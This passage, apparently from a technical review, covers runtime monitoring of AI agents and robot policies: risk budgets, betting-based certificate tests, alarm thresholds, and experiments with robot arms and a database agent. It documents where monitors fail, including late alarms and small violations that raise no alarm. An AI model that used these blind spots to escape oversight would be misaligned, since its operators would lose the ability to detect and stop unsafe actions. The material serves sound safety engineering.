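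The risk budget can also warn that the estimates are wrong if the monitor assigns it by state. Suppose the monitor considers states A and B equally likely and changes a budget of 5% to 8% in A and 2% in B, which average 5%. If A occurs 80% of the time, the average next budget is 6.8%, and over many such splits the budget tends to grow. If the estimates are right, at most 5% of runs that start with a budget of 1% should ever reach 20%, so reaching it can trigger an alarm. Under plain subtraction, the budget can only fall before a failure, so it gives no such warning.

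Cao and colleagues test a certificate by betting on the observed changes in its value. Checking whether the value has risen 20-fold is a special case of their test with a fixed betting rule. Their rule instead adapts the stake to recent changes. For one invalid certificate, the adaptive rule raised alarms more often than the false-alarm limit from 78% of starting states, compared with 24% for the fixed rule.

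The designer can also vary the alarm threshold over a run of known length. A "patient" threshold starts high and falls to the usual level, which prevents some early false alarms. An "impatient" one starts low and reacts sooner, but it weakens the limit on false alarms. At the setting used for a robot arm, a nominal limit of 10% became about 27%.

A vision-language-action policy controlled the robot arm. This type of model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Cao and colleagues introduced six faults, such as rotating the movement commands or pushing the hand with a constant force. They counted a run as unsafe if the arm left its workspace. Without intervention, 83 of 180 faulty runs were unsafe. When each alarm stopped the motors and locked the joints, 19 were unsafe. The standard threshold would have left 40 unsafe runs, and the patient threshold 65. There were no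 alarms in runs without a fault.

In many of the remaining unsafe runs, the arm left its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the test had gathered enough evidence. Stopping also didn't increase the number of completed tasks. Of the 180 faulty runs, 10 completed the task with the stop, compared with 12 without it. After the researchers used the recorded runs to correct the policy's movements, 101 runs succeeded and one was unsafe, though these runs started from the same positions as before.

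The arm can also drift towards the edge of its workspace in a way the certificate allows for. Cao and colleagues don't count the lack of an alarm in that case as an error.

#### Violations in only a few places

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to certificates for other goals, such as eventually reaching a target. In its example, a robot's distance from its target should shrink on average at every step. The robot slips back too often on one steep stretch, but its progress on flat ground can hide this in the overall average. The monitor therefore predicts the next change from earlier changes in nearby states and stakes more where the certificate has failed before.

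It also reserves part of its starting wealth to open new betting accounts during the run, so earlier losses can't use up everything. A new account with a hundredth of the starting wealth has to grow 2,000-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes about two and a half times as long.

The probability of an alarm before the first violation is at most $\delta$. They also prove an upper bound on the delay for a persistent violation. Scale the changes so that none is above 1 or below −1, and suppose their average is at least $\varepsilon$ too high. A bettor with wealth $w$ and a fixed stake of $\varepsilon/2$ then raises an alarm with probability at least $1-\gamma$ within

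$$\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta w\gamma}$$

steps. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $w = 1$ and 5% for both $\delta$ and $\gamma$, that is about 4,800 steps, far more than the database agent's 1,000 calls.

The simulations confirm that small violations are hard to find. Each setting had 50 runs and a 5% false-alarm limit:

| System and disturbance | Share of steps in violation | Runs with an alarm, all past data weighted equally | Runs with an alarm, nearby states weighted more | Median delay with nearby states |
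|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 24.9% | 0 | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 37.6% | 0 | 50 | 732 |
| Water tanks, milder disturbance | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Water tanks, stronger disturbance | 11.0% | 0 | 34 | 28,507 |
| Feedback controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 16 | – |
| Feedback controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 | 50 | 2,264 |

The slightly weakened controller violated the condition at every step, yet most of its runs ended without an alarm, so the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that a certificate is valid.

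### What the alarm can still change

After an alarm sounds, the outcome depends on how the monitor can respond. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured this for simulated robot arms. They saved the complete state of the simulation throughout each run, then returned to the saved points and tried different responses, running 128,340 continuations in total.

One robot policy failed in 66 runs. Only 14 of those runs had a saved point from which carrying on had at least a 50% chance of success, by a cautious estimate. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which it paused, sometimes put down the object, and pulled back before trying again. The other 32 runs had no such point under either response. But for two deliberately weakened policies, fewer runs were recoverable with the script than by carrying on.

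Alarms often came too late. When the response to an alarm was to carry on, every monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the last recoverable point, counting only runs that had such a point. But for one of the two policies, that point often came early, so even random alarms were late about 73% of the time. Late alarms alone therefore don't show that a monitor is bad at detecting failures.

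The researchers then compared the time saved by stopping a failed run with the loss from stopping a good one. They counted one reset as equal to the time of ten typical successful runs. On that basis, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. One real monitor caught 88% of failures, but on average at step 133 of 220. To be worth using, it needed a false-alarm rate of at most 1.0%. Its actual rate was 7.3%, so never intervening would have been better. When alarms triggered the scripted recovery instead of a reset, the monitors' extra loss fell by a factor of 3 to 13.

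These costs don't carry over to the database agent. Every failure in the study was a timeout, which wastes a little time, whereas the loss of a customer database could justify many false alarms. The dependence on the response does carry over. Let $\tau$ be the step at which the alarm sounds, or the end of the run if there is none. If the true risk is at most $k$ times the charge, then

$$P(\text{any failure}) \le k\,E\Big[\sum_{t \le \tau} c_t\Big] + E\big[b(s_\tau)\big],$$

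where $b(s_\tau)$ is the true risk of the fallback from the state at the alarm, or zero if there was no alarm. The first term depends on how much the monitor permits before the alarm, and the second on whether the fallback still works. The false-alarm limit $\delta$ appears in neither. It protects the agent's usefulness by limiting how often a monitor with correct estimates interrupts the work. A stricter limit requires more evidence and so tends to lengthen the delay.

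An alarm also means the fallback may be riskier than estimated, because the monitor usually calculates its reserve from the same model. If every risk is actually twice the database monitor's estimate, stopping mid-migration carries a 0.6% risk instead of the 0.3% in reserve. The company should therefore test the fallback separately, for example by interrupting migrations on a copy of the database.

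A monitor that charges an upper bound on the risk needs evidence of safety before it permits a call. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) points out that such a rule can impose the fallback even when the true risk is acceptable, because the bound is still wide. Scarce data therefore restrict what the agent can do, whereas with an alarm they delay detection, and a failure can happen in the meantime.
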